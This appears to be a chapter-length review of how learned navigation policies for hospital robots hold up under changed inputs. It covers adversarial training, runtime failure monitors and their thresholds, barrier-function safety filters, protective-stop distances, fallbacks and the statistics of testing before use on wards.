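Researchers disagree about whether training against worst cases also prepares a policy for ordinary changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies for Atari video games with simple changes to the image. In Bank Heist, turning the image by 1.4 degrees reduced an ordinary policy's score by 99.7%, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction reduced the score by 98.5%. A perturbation computed to mislead the policy reduced it by 98.2%. Policies with state-of-the-art adversarial training were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of the simple changes.

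One possible explanation is that adversarial training only rewards a policy for withstanding changes inside the allowed set. A rotated or brighter image lies far outside that set, and the policy may have learned to withstand tiny changes by relying more on coarse features that rotation or brightness alters. The experiments used games, so the size of the effect on a robot is unknown.

Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, found that ordinary PPO matched or beat two adversarial methods under most kinds of observation error on a simulated cart and pole. The adversarial methods had trained against pushes on the cart instead of false readings, which weakens the result as evidence against adversarial training. In the same tests, a lasting error did much more damage than random noise, while a false reading that lasted two steps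 did none.

The reason to search for the worst combinations of input changes is that harmful ones are rare. If a trolley hiding a patient, low sun blinding the laser, and a camera still adjusting its exposure each occur independently in one run out of a hundred, all three coincide about once in a million runs. Random training may never produce that combination, but a search can look for it directly. A search can also miss harmful changes. Vinitsky (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that policies trained against a single opponent often failed against new ones. Training against a group of opponents did about as well as domain randomisation, though these opponents disturbed the robot's movement and not its inputs.

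For ward robots, it is more promising to search for the worst case among changes that can happen on a ward, such as where lamps and trolleys stand or how late an order arrives, than among independent changes to thousands of pixels. Those pixel changes bear little resemblance to dim light or a trolley in the way.

How much nominal performance to give up depends on how often inputs change. If a robust policy loses c points in normal runs and gains g points in altered ones, it does better on average when the share of altered runs exceeds

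c / (c + g)

In the game Freeway, Zhang and colleagues' method lowered the normal score from 34 to 30 and raised the score under attack from 0 to 30. The method therefore gives a higher average score if more than 4/34, or about 12%, of runs are attacked. The cancer-treatment policy trained on faulty readings similarly performed worse with accurate readings and better with faulty ones.

An average score is a poor guide when the two kinds of failure differ in seriousness. With the delivery robot's example rewards of −1 per second and −1,000 for hitting someone, a policy that adds six seconds per trip is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one collision in 167 trips. Few hospitals would accept a collision to save 1,000 seconds. If the designer raises the penalty to 100,000, the same delay is worthwhile if it prevents one collision in about 17,000 trips, but the robot may also stop going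 through doorways. The designer has to choose the penalty before training, and no robustness method can determine the right one.

Worst-case training best fits deliberate tampering, because only then is there a real opponent. Pedley and colleagues distinguish attacks during training, which corrupt the rewards, the environment or the stored data, from attacks on a finished policy through its inputs. Training against altered inputs addresses only the second kind, and only for alterations within the set allowed in training. Keeping the network secret is weak protection, since a perturbation designed for one model can also cause errors in another. Hospitals therefore also need ordinary security: control over who can change training data and software, authenticated messages from the record system, and independent sensors that an attacker would have to spoof simultaneously.

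## Detecting bad inputs and stopping safely

Training can prepare a policy only for changes its designers thought of, so engineers add further layers of protection. Input checks reject readings that are late, missing or implausible. A runtime monitor estimates whether the policy is about to fail. A safety filter alters commands that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. A protective stop halts the motors when something enters a zone around the robot, whatever the policy commands.

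### Checking the inputs

The simplest checks use the age and content of each message. If two successive camera images are identical in every pixel, the camera has probably frozen, because noise makes live images differ slightly. If the record system sends a short signal every few seconds, even when there is no work, the robot can tell an empty task list from a lost connection.

A stronger check compares each reading with a prediction. A robot that drives at 1 m/s towards a wall 3.0 m away should measure 2.9 m a tenth of a second later. If it measures 4.5 m, either the sensor is wrong or something has changed, such as a door opening in that wall. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing vehicle that enters a degraded mode when readings differ moderately from predictions. It makes an emergency stop when large differences affect one critical sensor,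 or satellite and laser positioning at the same time.

The robot can also compare two sensors. In the earlier example of a person behind glass, the camera and laser readings were 2.0 m apart. With typical errors of 0.3 m for the camera and 0.05 m for the laser, the expected difference between two readings of the same object is about √(0.3² + 0.05²) = 0.30 m. The actual difference is more than six times that, which justifies an alarm.

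*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such a disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong. It suggests predicting the scene from the previous moments and distrusting the sensor whose readings differ more from the prediction. This would expose a camera that someone has just splashed, but not a laser that has been measuring through the same pane for several seconds, because the laser's readings would change as predicted.

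### Predicting that the policy will fail

A monitor can measure how far the current observation lies from the training data. If a feature averaged 120 in training with a standard deviation of 10, a value of 80 is four standard deviations below the mean. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to thousands of features and accounts for correlations between them.

An unfamiliar input does not always make a policy fail. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model trained by imitation, under seven kinds of input shift in simulation, and OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 shifted runs. The paper's detector, trained on examples of all seven shifts, recognised 84.6% of the shifted inputs and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the normal ones. It recognised all the inputs with a moved camera but only 72.5% of those with changed lighting. It also checks only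 the first image of a run, so it would miss lights dimmed later in the run.

Disagreement between several networks is another warning sign. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) trains several imitation policies separately on the same recordings. The robot follows the average of their actions, and a wide spread among those actions indicates an unfamiliar situation. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes in situations the data doesn't cover. If none of the recordings contained glass, all the networks may steer the robot into it with too little disagreement to trigger a warning.

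A variant that needs fewer resources draws many actions from a single policy and compares them. This can mislead, because the actions may differ when the policy has two good options, such as passing a trolley on the left or on the right. It can also be slow. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.45 seconds per step for STAC, which draws 256 plans and checks whether successive plans agree. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel almost 1.5 metres in that time. The paper's own score, which measures how unusual the observation is, took about 0.04 seconds.

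The policy's internal features often provide a better signal. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the features from a VLA's last layer into a small network trained on successful and failed runs to output a failure score. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a similar monitor in simulation. With a black rectangle over part of the image, the monitor rated a moment shortly before a failure as riskier than one from earlier in a failed run 97% of the time. Disagreement between sampled actions did so 50% of the time, which is chance. When the image was shifted instead, the feature monitor's figure dropped to 69%. Both of the monitor's figures are optimistic because its training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions.

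Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compared monitors by the share of failures they caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that picked runs at random and raised the alarm at the start would score 20. These are results for simulated tasks:

| What the monitor uses | Familiar tasks | Tasks that need a new skill |
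|---|---|---|
| Distance to recorded successes and failures (Mahalanobis) | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| Agreement between successive plans (STAC) | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Policy features (SAFE) | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Policy features (VLA-TuG, the new method) | 67.8 | 39.0 |

Distance worked best on familiar tasks but was worse than chance on new ones. VLA-TuG learns only from the moments before each failure, because later moments show what a failed attempt looks like rather than what leads to one. It scored 25.8, barely above chance, on a real robot with an unfamiliar task.

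### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor outputs a score, and engineers have to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from held-out runs, meaning successful runs that played no part in training the monitor. In the simplest version, engineers note the highest score in each run and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For n runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

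k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 runs and α = 10%, k is 18. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places among the old ones. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, which happens 10% of the time.

This simple method of guaranteeing a false-alarm rate needs no assumption about how the monitor's scores are distributed, but it does need enough successful runs. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) had ten for each real-robot task. With ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is one in 11. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% takes 99 runs. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, and even a monitor whose score was pure noise would meet the same false-alarm limit.

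*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only if old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that they differ only by chance. An input shift breaks this condition. Suppose the highest score in each successful daytime run follows a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2. A threshold of 1.26 then falsely flags 10% of these runs. If dim light at night raises every score by 0.2, the same threshold flags 39% of successful runs.

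Xu and colleagues found this problem on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They set thresholds in the original conditions, then crumpled the towel beforehand or changed its colour. With most scores, the monitor flagged many successful runs, sometimes nearly all of them. The team suggests that some of these runs were slow and jerky enough to justify a warning. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but a hospital would have to collect such runs for each change.

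Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the calibration 14 times with different tasks and runs. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of these repetitions on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on new ones. The result on familiar tasks is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the target only on average over many calibrations. Their alternative method sets limits on both false alarms and missed failures. Every threshold it issued met both limits on familiar tasks, and 40% to 86% met the false-alarm limit on new ones. It withheld a threshold in four to seven of the 14 repetitions, depending on the target, which is more useful to a hospital than issuing one that gives false confidence.

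Engineers can also include altered runs in the calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs that trained and calibrated a SAFE monitor. The monitor then separated failures from successes better, both in simulation and on a real arm. With one of the two policies on the real arm, however, predicting failure every time would still have scored higher on F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

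### Detection rates and warning time

Römer and colleagues combined two warnings, one for unfamiliar observations and one for scattered actions, in three simulated and two real tasks. Zhu and colleagues used simulation only. All the policies learned by imitation:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | When, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues: both warnings, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% on average |
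| Römer and colleagues: both warnings, conformal thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% on average |
| Römer and colleagues: either warning, conformal thresholds | 93% | 57% | 20% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues: any alarm in the first 60 actions | 84% | 51% | 27% or earlier |
| Zhu and colleagues: score at action 60 only | 71% | 13% | 27% |

The best-known result, 91% of failures caught, comes from a threshold without a conformal guarantee. With both warnings and conformal thresholds, the monitor flagged 16% of successful runs, above the target of at most 10% false alarms. Some of those runs took place under changed conditions, and the team had also reused its calibration runs to train part of the monitor.

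Few studies give the warning time in seconds. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a balancing policy when a fall seems likely. Under the hardest pushes, apparently in simulation, its confident prediction of a fall came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. A wheeled robot moving at 1 m/s would often need longer than that to stop. Monitors are therefore better suited to problems that develop over several seconds, such as a robot gradually getting lost, than to a person stepping into the robot's path.

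### Altering unsafe commands

A safety filter acts on every command. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that stays at zero or above as long as the robot is safe. For a robot driving straight at a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance to it, and suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m away. Then

h = d − 0.5

The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left:

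dh/dt ≥ −γh

Since the distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, this becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ γ (d − 0.5)

With γ = 0.5 per second, the limit is 1.0 m/s at a distance of 2.5 m, 0.5 m/s at 1.5 m, and zero at 0.5 m. If the policy keeps commanding 1.0 m/s, the filter starts reducing the command when the robot is 2.5 m away. The robot then has to brake at γv, which is at most 0.5 m/s² here. With γ = 2 per second, it would start braking later and have to brake at up to 2 m/s², which may be more than its brakes can deliver.

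The filter uses the measured distance, so a wrong measurement can weaken or remove its protection. If the laser overestimates every distance by 20 cm, the robot stops 30 cm from the obstacle instead of 50 cm. If it overestimates by 60 cm, the robot hits the obstacle at about 5 cm/s. If a glass pane is 1.0 m away and the laser measures the wall behind it at 4.0 m, the filter calculates a limit of 1.75 m/s instead of the correct 0.25 m/s. It then passes the policy's command of 1.0 m/s unchanged, and the robot drives into the pane at that speed.

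Designers can subtract the largest expected error from the measured distance. That works for 5 cm of range noise, but the 3 m margin needed for glass would keep the robot out of every corridor. More elaborate filters have similar limits. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that one robust filter keeps its guarantee when errors are small, but warns that setting its safety terms too high makes the commands fluctuate sharply. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that this filter's terms do not adapt when the error grows, which can lead to safety violations.

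A moving person changes the calculation too. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes

v ≤ 0.5 (d − 0.5) − 1.6

which is negative whenever the person is closer than 3.7 m. The robot would then have to back away, and it can do so only if the space behind it is free.

### How far ahead the robot must detect someone

The protective stop does not depend on the policy or the filter. Suppose the robot drives at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.0 m/s². Its stopping distance is

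1.0 × 0.3 + 1.0² / (2 × 1.0) = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 m

and stopping takes 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 seconds. A person who keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.08 m in that time. The robot must therefore detect the person about 2.9 m away to be stationary when they meet. At 0.5 m/s, the same calculation gives about 1.6 m.

The calculation also gives a speed limit for doorways. A robot that drives 0.4 m from a wall may detect a person in a doorway only 36 cm before the door post, as in the earlier example. To stop within 36 cm, it must drive no faster than 0.6 m/s.

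These distances contain no margin. According to Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards*, the usual formula for a protected area around a machine is

S = K × T + C + A

where K is the person's approach speed, T is the total time from detection to standstill, C allows for a part of the body reaching in ahead of the detected part, and A is a further supplement. For a laser 190 mm above the floor, C is 1,200 − 0.4 × 190 = 1,124 mm. Added to the 2.9 m, that makes 4.0 m.

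Few mobile robots could use a zone this long. Omron's *Mobile Robot LD-250 Assembly Instructions* list a maximum safety range of 3 m for the laser, although it typically measures distances up to 15 m. A longer zone would also stop the robot for almost everyone who walked towards it in a corridor. The examples in a manual from SICK, which makes safety scanners, include only the vehicle's speed, on the assumption that people recognise the danger and stand still. This shortens the zone from 2.9 m to 0.8 m plus margins. The assumption is reasonable for trained warehouse workers, but on a ward it fails for a patient with poor sight or dementia, or a nurse walking backwards while pulling a bed.

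### What safety scanners miss

A safety-rated laser scanner continuously checks its own electronics and can stop the motors directly if it detects an object in its protective zone or an internal fault. The rating covers how reliably the scanner performs these functions and does not guarantee that the laser can detect every object.

*Obstacle detection*, MiR's support page for its mobile robots, lists the familiar problems laser scanners have with glass, strong light and objects above or below the beam, and adds that the scanners cannot reliably detect descending stairs.

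If a ward robot meets someone who has fallen, its scanner beam passes over an arm or a lower leg on the floor, because these are well below 190 mm. Mounting the scanner lower would help, but then door sills and cable covers might stop the robot. On vehicles, SICK considers it sufficient to use a resolution of 70 mm, which is enough to detect a leg, but a scanner with that setting is not guaranteed to detect an infusion pole 30 mm wide.

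The protective stop is only partly independent of a policy that steers by laser. Its separate electronics protect against a software crash, but both lasers measure through the same pane of glass. A contact bumper or an ultrasonic sensor would fail for different reasons.

### Choosing a fallback on a ward

Stopping is less reliably safe in a hospital than in many factories, because a robot that stops in a corridor may block a bed that staff are rushing to an operating theatre.

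In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot on a hospital floor plan with 50 moving people. Two or three stretchers came along a narrow corridor at 3.0 m/s, leaving no room to pass. The robot could not escape by reversing along the corridor because its top speed was 2.85 m/s. A conventional planner, not a learned policy, steered it towards its goal.

The filter has several fallbacks, including stopping, reversing, swerving in 12 directions and driving into a nearby room. At each step, it simulates every fallback for the next 7.2 seconds and discards those that would lead to a collision. From the rest, it picks the one that leaves the robot the widest choice of permissible commands, and changes the planner's command as little as that fallback allows. The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases, collided or had no permissible command left in 12, and ran out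 of time in two.

Five existing filters succeeded in 0 to 14 cases. Most had only a single fallback, retracing the robot's route, so the comparison favours the new filter. But a version with the same library of fallbacks succeeded only once when it picked whichever one changed the planner's command least. Having a room to escape to did not help if the robot committed to it too late.

The simulation assumes that the robot detects obstacles correctly and is allowed to enter the rooms. On a ward, the nearest room may be closed, full, or occupied by a patient in isolation, so staff would have to mark suitable waiting places on the map. The simulated sensing range is 24 m, and a stretcher first detected at that distance reaches a stationary robot in eight seconds. A robot that drives at 1 m/s can cover at most 8 m in that time, so waiting places would have to be less than about 16 m apart.

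*Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a simpler rule for a conventional planner. When a person blocks a corridor that is too narrow for both, the robot backs out and waits at the side. If the person keeps walking towards it, the robot may stop in the corridor, which the paper presents as better than a collision.

Any fallback that involves driving needs working sensors, so the right choice depends on what has failed. A hospital could assign fallbacks like this:

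| Fault | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Camera dark or smeared, laser normal | Slow down and let a laser-based planner drive to a waiting place |
| Laser or protective stop out of order | Stop at once and call staff, who push the robot aside by hand |
| Task list out of date | Drive to a waiting place and ask for confirmation |
| Monitor alarm, all sensors apparently normal | Hand over to a conventional planner at low speed |

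The second row works only if staff can release the brakes without a technician. The robot also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. Driving slowly reduces motion blur, so a camera alarm may clear as soon as the robot slows down and come back as soon as it speeds up. Requiring several seconds of normal scores at the higher speed, or a person's approval, prevents the robot from switching back and forth.

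### What false alarms do to staff

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails. If a share π of trips would fail, and the monitor catches a share β of those and wrongly flags a share α of the others, then the share of real alarms, as Podolinsky and colleagues calculate it, is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π) α)

Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips a day and two would fail. With the 91% detection rate and 35% false-alarm rate of Römer and colleagues' monitor, staff would get about 36 alarms a day, fewer than two of them real. If each false alarm took a nurse three minutes, false alarms would take up more than an hour and a half of nurses' time a day. With a 1% false-alarm rate and the same detection rate, staff would get about three alarms a day, about two of them real.

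Podolinsky and colleagues' method guarantees that at least 58% to 71% of alarms are real on benchmark tasks where failures are common. The same monitor would produce mostly false alarms on a ward where the robot rarely fails.

Nurses who find that 19 out of 20 alarms are false may start to clear them without looking, or switch the robot off. All 14 fall alarms from the Spanish patrol robot were false, which gave staff little reason to respond quickly to the next one. Designers can reduce the burden by having the robot respond to weak alarms itself, for instance by slowing down, and call a nurse only if the alarm persists. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over a short window greatly reduced false alarms compared with reacting to single moments, and delayed detection only slightly. That delay is acceptable for a robot that is getting lost, but the protective stop has to react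 to the first valid detection, so its false alarms have to be reduced in other ways. The Robot Report, a trade publication, advises making the protective zone no larger than necessary.

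## Measuring robustness before use near patients

The detection rates and stopping distances so far come from laboratories, simulations and calculations. Before a robot carries medicines past patients, someone has to measure how the whole robot behaves when the light, the view, the laser readings or the records change. Hospital studies of learned policies do not always include these tests.

### What a hospital study from May 2026 tested

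*Research on Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Methods for AGVs* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery vehicle for hospital corridors, trained by reinforcement learning with guidance from 30 recorded drives by human experts. The vehicle finds obstacles with two cameras and an object detector. Running the detector throughout training would have been slow, so the team trained the policy on simulated detector outputs in a simple two-dimensional corridor. They then tested the policy with the real detector in a three-dimensional corridor built with a game engine.

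With one fixed obstacle, such as a bench or a waste bin, the vehicle reached its destination in 98.1% of runs. With eight, the rate was 94.8% according to the paper's table. The text gives 94.2%, which is probably a misprint because only the table's figure fits the stated drop of 3.3 percentage points. Moving pedestrians were much harder to avoid, and the success rate fell from 97.6% with one to 78.7% with eight. With a standard PPO policy and the same detector, it fell from 89.7% to 41.6%.

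Luo and colleagues report 500 runs per condition, so chance alone could shift these figures by two to four percentage points. Any rate calculated from 500 runs is a multiple of 0.2%, so 98.1% and 78.7% must be averages or come from a different number of runs.

None of the navigation tests changed the lighting, blocked or dirtied a camera, or added noise to a sensor. The team added random noise only when altering the 3,500 hospital photographs it used for the detector. The published comparison of detectors covers only three images. The vehicle also received its position from simulated satellite navigation, which rarely works inside a hospital. The study therefore measures robustness to crowded corridors but does not show how the policy would perform with altered inputs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their simulators and reality, and plan trials with real vehicles in hospitals.

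### Five stages of testing

A sensible order starts with cheap tests that cannot hurt anyone and moves towards the ward:

| Stage | What engineers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded sensor data | Whether an altered input changes the policy's command | Where the changed command would have taken the robot |
| Simulation | How whole trips end, in thousands of variations | The effect of anything missing from the simulator |
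| Real robot with injected faults | How exposure, delays and brakes work together | How people react to the robot |
| Mock ward with actors | What happens when people meet the robot at curtains, doors and beds | How ill or confused patients behave |
| Supervised runs on site | How the robot copes with the ward's own light, glass, traffic and records | How often rare failures occur |

In a replay test, engineers drive the robot through the ward by hand for a few nights and record every sensor. They then run the policy on a computer, first on the original recordings and then with the images darkened or the laser scans delayed, and count how often its command changes noticeably. Ten hours of recording at ten decisions a second give 360,000 comparisons. But if the policy would have turned left where the driver went straight on, the next recorded image still shows the view straight ahead. Replay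 therefore can't show how errors build up in closed loop, where each command affects what the robot senses next. Off-policy evaluation of treatment policies has the same limit.

A simulator responds to the policy's actions, so the choice of scenes matters more. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* describes a useful set of scenes for a conventional planner. In one, intensive-care staff suddenly rush to a patient's bed. Others cover a narrow hallway, a door crossing and the approach to a bed. The researchers presented the results to staff at a hospital in Rome, who know which manoeuvres would get in the way.

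Engineers can inject faults into a real robot through its software, for instance by dropping every third image, or physically, by smearing the lens. Software faults are easy to repeat exactly, but darkening an image in software leaves out the motion blur that movement can cause in dim light. It is better to test lighting by changing the room lights, and to use software to simulate lost connections and late records.

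In a mock ward, an actor can step out from behind a curtain at an agreed moment 20 times in a row, which nobody could ask of a patient. A padded dummy has to replace the actor if the test might end in a collision. Most actors are healthy and expect the robot, so they will probably get out of its way faster than a patient with a walking frame.

### A test matrix for the delivery robot

For the delivery robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a task list, a test plan might include these conditions:

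| Input | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Lighting | Daylight; night lighting; amber lamps; low sun through a window; lights switched off during the run |
| Occlusion | None; a trolley in front of a person; a drawn curtain; a smeared lens |
| Laser | Normal; a black trolley; a glass partition |
| Records | Correct; a bed change entered 40 minutes late; connection lost |

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations, so testing each one 60 times takes 10,800 runs. At five minutes per run, including scene setup, a real robot would need 900 hours, or more than 22 working weeks.

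Changing one input at a time takes only 12 set-ups, or 720 runs, but misses failures that occur only when two changes are combined, like those in the LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests.

A pairwise design includes every combination of two conditions at least once, and needs only 20 set-ups here. Number the lighting conditions i from 0 to 4 and the occlusion conditions j from 0 to 3. Then test all 20 pairs of i and j, each with

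laser condition = (i + j) mod 3 and record condition = (i + 2j) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by three. At 60 runs per set-up, that makes 1,200 runs, a ninth of the full matrix.

The smaller design doesn't cover every triple combination, because each pair of lighting and occlusion conditions occurs with only one of the three laser conditions. If the robot fails only when night lighting, a trolley and a glass partition coincide, the design has a two-in-three chance of omitting that combination. Engineers can add by hand the triples that staff consider likely or dangerous.

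The failure rate to expect on a ward is the average over the conditions in the test matrix, weighted by how common each condition is on that ward. If the robot fails in 1% of daytime trips and 6% of night trips, and 30% of its trips are at night, it fails in 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5% of trips overall. The unweighted average, 3.5%, is too high because it counts night trips as half of all trips.

### Searching for failures

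A failure search uses the results so far to choose the next test. If the simulated robot passes very close to a person in dim light, the search tries slightly dimmer light or has the person appear a little later, until the robot hits someone. This usually finds a failure in far fewer runs than working through a matrix of test conditions.

The share of failed runs is much higher in such a search than on a ward, because the search picks difficult cases on purpose. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common each case is on the ward. Suppose night lighting, a trolley and glass coincide in 0.1% of real trips but in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and the robot fails in 20 of those 100. The combination would cause a failure in 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 of real trips, or one in 5,000. If the engineers had drawn 1,000 real trips at random, they would have met the combination about once.

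A search can keep finding variants of the same failure and miss a different one. It also varies only what its designers included, so if every simulated floor is dry, it will not find errors caused by reflections on wet floors.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

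(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a policy completes 60 runs without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 4.9%. RoHIL's perfect scores, each from 60 runs, are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 20. A single failure in 60 runs raises the limit to 7.7%.

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trips takes about 30,000 trips without a failure. If one trip fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. At 100 trips a day, 30,000 trips take 300 days, and a robot that fails once in 10,000 trips still fails about every 100 days. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the policy.

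Sixty runs per combination are too few to identify the weak spots in the test matrix. If the true failure rate were 1% everywhere, about 98 of the 180 combinations would show no failures. If all 10,800 runs succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.028% for the whole matrix but 4.9% for each combination.

These limits assume that the runs are independent. Ten runs on one evening share the same lamps, floor and camera settings, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If m runs in a session have a correlation of r, the number of runs has to be divided by

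1 + (m − 1) · r

With ten runs per session and a correlation of r = 0.2 between runs in the same session, the design effect is 2.8, so 60 runs give only as much information as about 21 independent runs. If all 60 succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 13% rather than 4.9%. Spreading the runs over many days and corridors is therefore worth the extra effort.

A separate protective stop can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to show that collisions are rare. Suppose the policy steers towards a person at most once in 1,000 trips, and the stop misses at most one in 100 such cases. Showing the first takes about 3,000 trips without a failure, and showing the second takes about 300 tests of the stop without a miss. Multiplying the two limits suggests at most one collision in 100,000 trips, which would take about 300,000 trips to test directly. The multiplication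 is valid only if the policy and the stop fail for unrelated reasons, so it does not hold near glass if both rely on lasers.

### Counting harm as well as arrivals

Success rates can hide dangerous behaviour. Compton and colleagues, for example, counted runs with collisions as successes. A severity-weighted measure multiplies the number of events of each kind by a weight and adds up the results:

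harm = Σ (weight of event × number of events)

Here are two invented policies with 100 trips each. Near misses can happen on trips that end in success:

| Event | Weight | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the right patient | 0 | 93 | 97 |
| Staff had to intervene | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Near miss | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Collision with a person | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted harm | | 17 | 132 |

Policy B has the higher success rate but does much more harm. A hundred trips are too few to be sure that B is more dangerous, since its single collision could be bad luck. The weights are also a value judgement, so a test report should always include the raw counts.

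A near miss needs a definition that a computer can apply, such as less than one second to contact at the current speeds. In training, Luo and colleagues penalised their vehicle for coming within 0.7 m of a pedestrian's side or 1.2 m of their front. Counting how often a robot comes this close would be useful in tests too, but they reported only arrivals, failures, collisions and extra time. Near misses are more common than collisions, so they show earlier whether a change to the policy has made the robot less safe.

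Collisions differ in severity as well. A loaded robot weighing 150 kg has 75 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and 19 joules at 0.5 m/s. In supervised tests, someone usually presses the stop button before a collision happens, so the log shows an intervention instead. Engineers can estimate whether the robot would have hit a person by simulating the next few seconds from the recorded positions.

For a delivery robot, success must mean reaching the right patient, not just the listed bed.

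### Whether simulators predict real performance

Testing in simulation saves effort only if the results carry over to real robots. The direct evidence on altered inputs comes from tabletop robot arms, mostly running vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained by imitation.

*REALM* (2025) describes a simulator and checks it with nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs, covering three VLAs, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Progress on the tasks in simulation correlated highly with progress in the real runs, both overall and for individual changes.

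*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared this simulator with two others, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER, using five VLAs and nine tasks. The team did 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs and ranked the policies by success rate in each setting. A rank correlation of 1 means that the simulator put them in the same order as the real robot, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated:

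| Simulator | Changes in light, blur and contrast | Changes in object layout | Average over all changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| *REALM* | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

Under visual changes, VLA-Arena ranked a policy called π0-FAST second of five, but that policy came last on the real robot. A hospital that relied on this simulator could have bought the wrong policy for night work. The other two simulators matched the real ranking better, but with only five policies, a random order reaches a correlation of 0.6 or more with the real one about one time in six. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each combination of policy, task and kind of change had only five real runs.

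In the same study, unfamiliar objects reduced the real robot's performance most, followed by altered layouts and then visual changes. *REALM* reproduced this order, whereas VLA-Arena exaggerated the effect of layout.

Training the policies briefly in the simulator before testing them there improved the simulator's predictions. With ten demonstrations per task, the average rank correlation for *REALM* rose from 0.70 to 0.88. With 20, the simulator became worse at predicting which changes would do most harm, apparently because the policies had adapted too closely to its scenes. The extra training also means that the tested policies differ slightly from the ones that run on the robot.

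A small number of real runs can correct a biased simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines them with many simulated runs and calculates a valid confidence interval for real performance. In the simplest version of this idea,

estimate = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in matched pairs

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The engineers repeat 50 of the set-ups on the real robot, which succeeds in 40, while the simulator predicted success in 44. The real success rate on those 50 set-ups is 8 percentage points below the predicted rate, so the engineers lower the 90% estimate to 82%. If the simulator predicted the wrong outcome in six of the 50, the standard error is 4.8 points, compared with 5.7 points for the real runs alone. The simulated runs therefore reduce the error about as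 much as 20 more real runs would, and a more accurate simulator would reduce it further.

### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. The policy then acts in the predicted video, so nobody has to model each bed and trolley by hand. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) points out that realistic images are not enough, because the predicted scene must also follow the robot's actions and lead to the same outcomes as in reality.

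World models predict a policy's real performance well under familiar conditions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies' scores in its world model correlated strongly with their real performance in four tasks and were slightly inflated. But the 20 starting set-ups for each task resembled the model's training data, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the scores would be with altered inputs.

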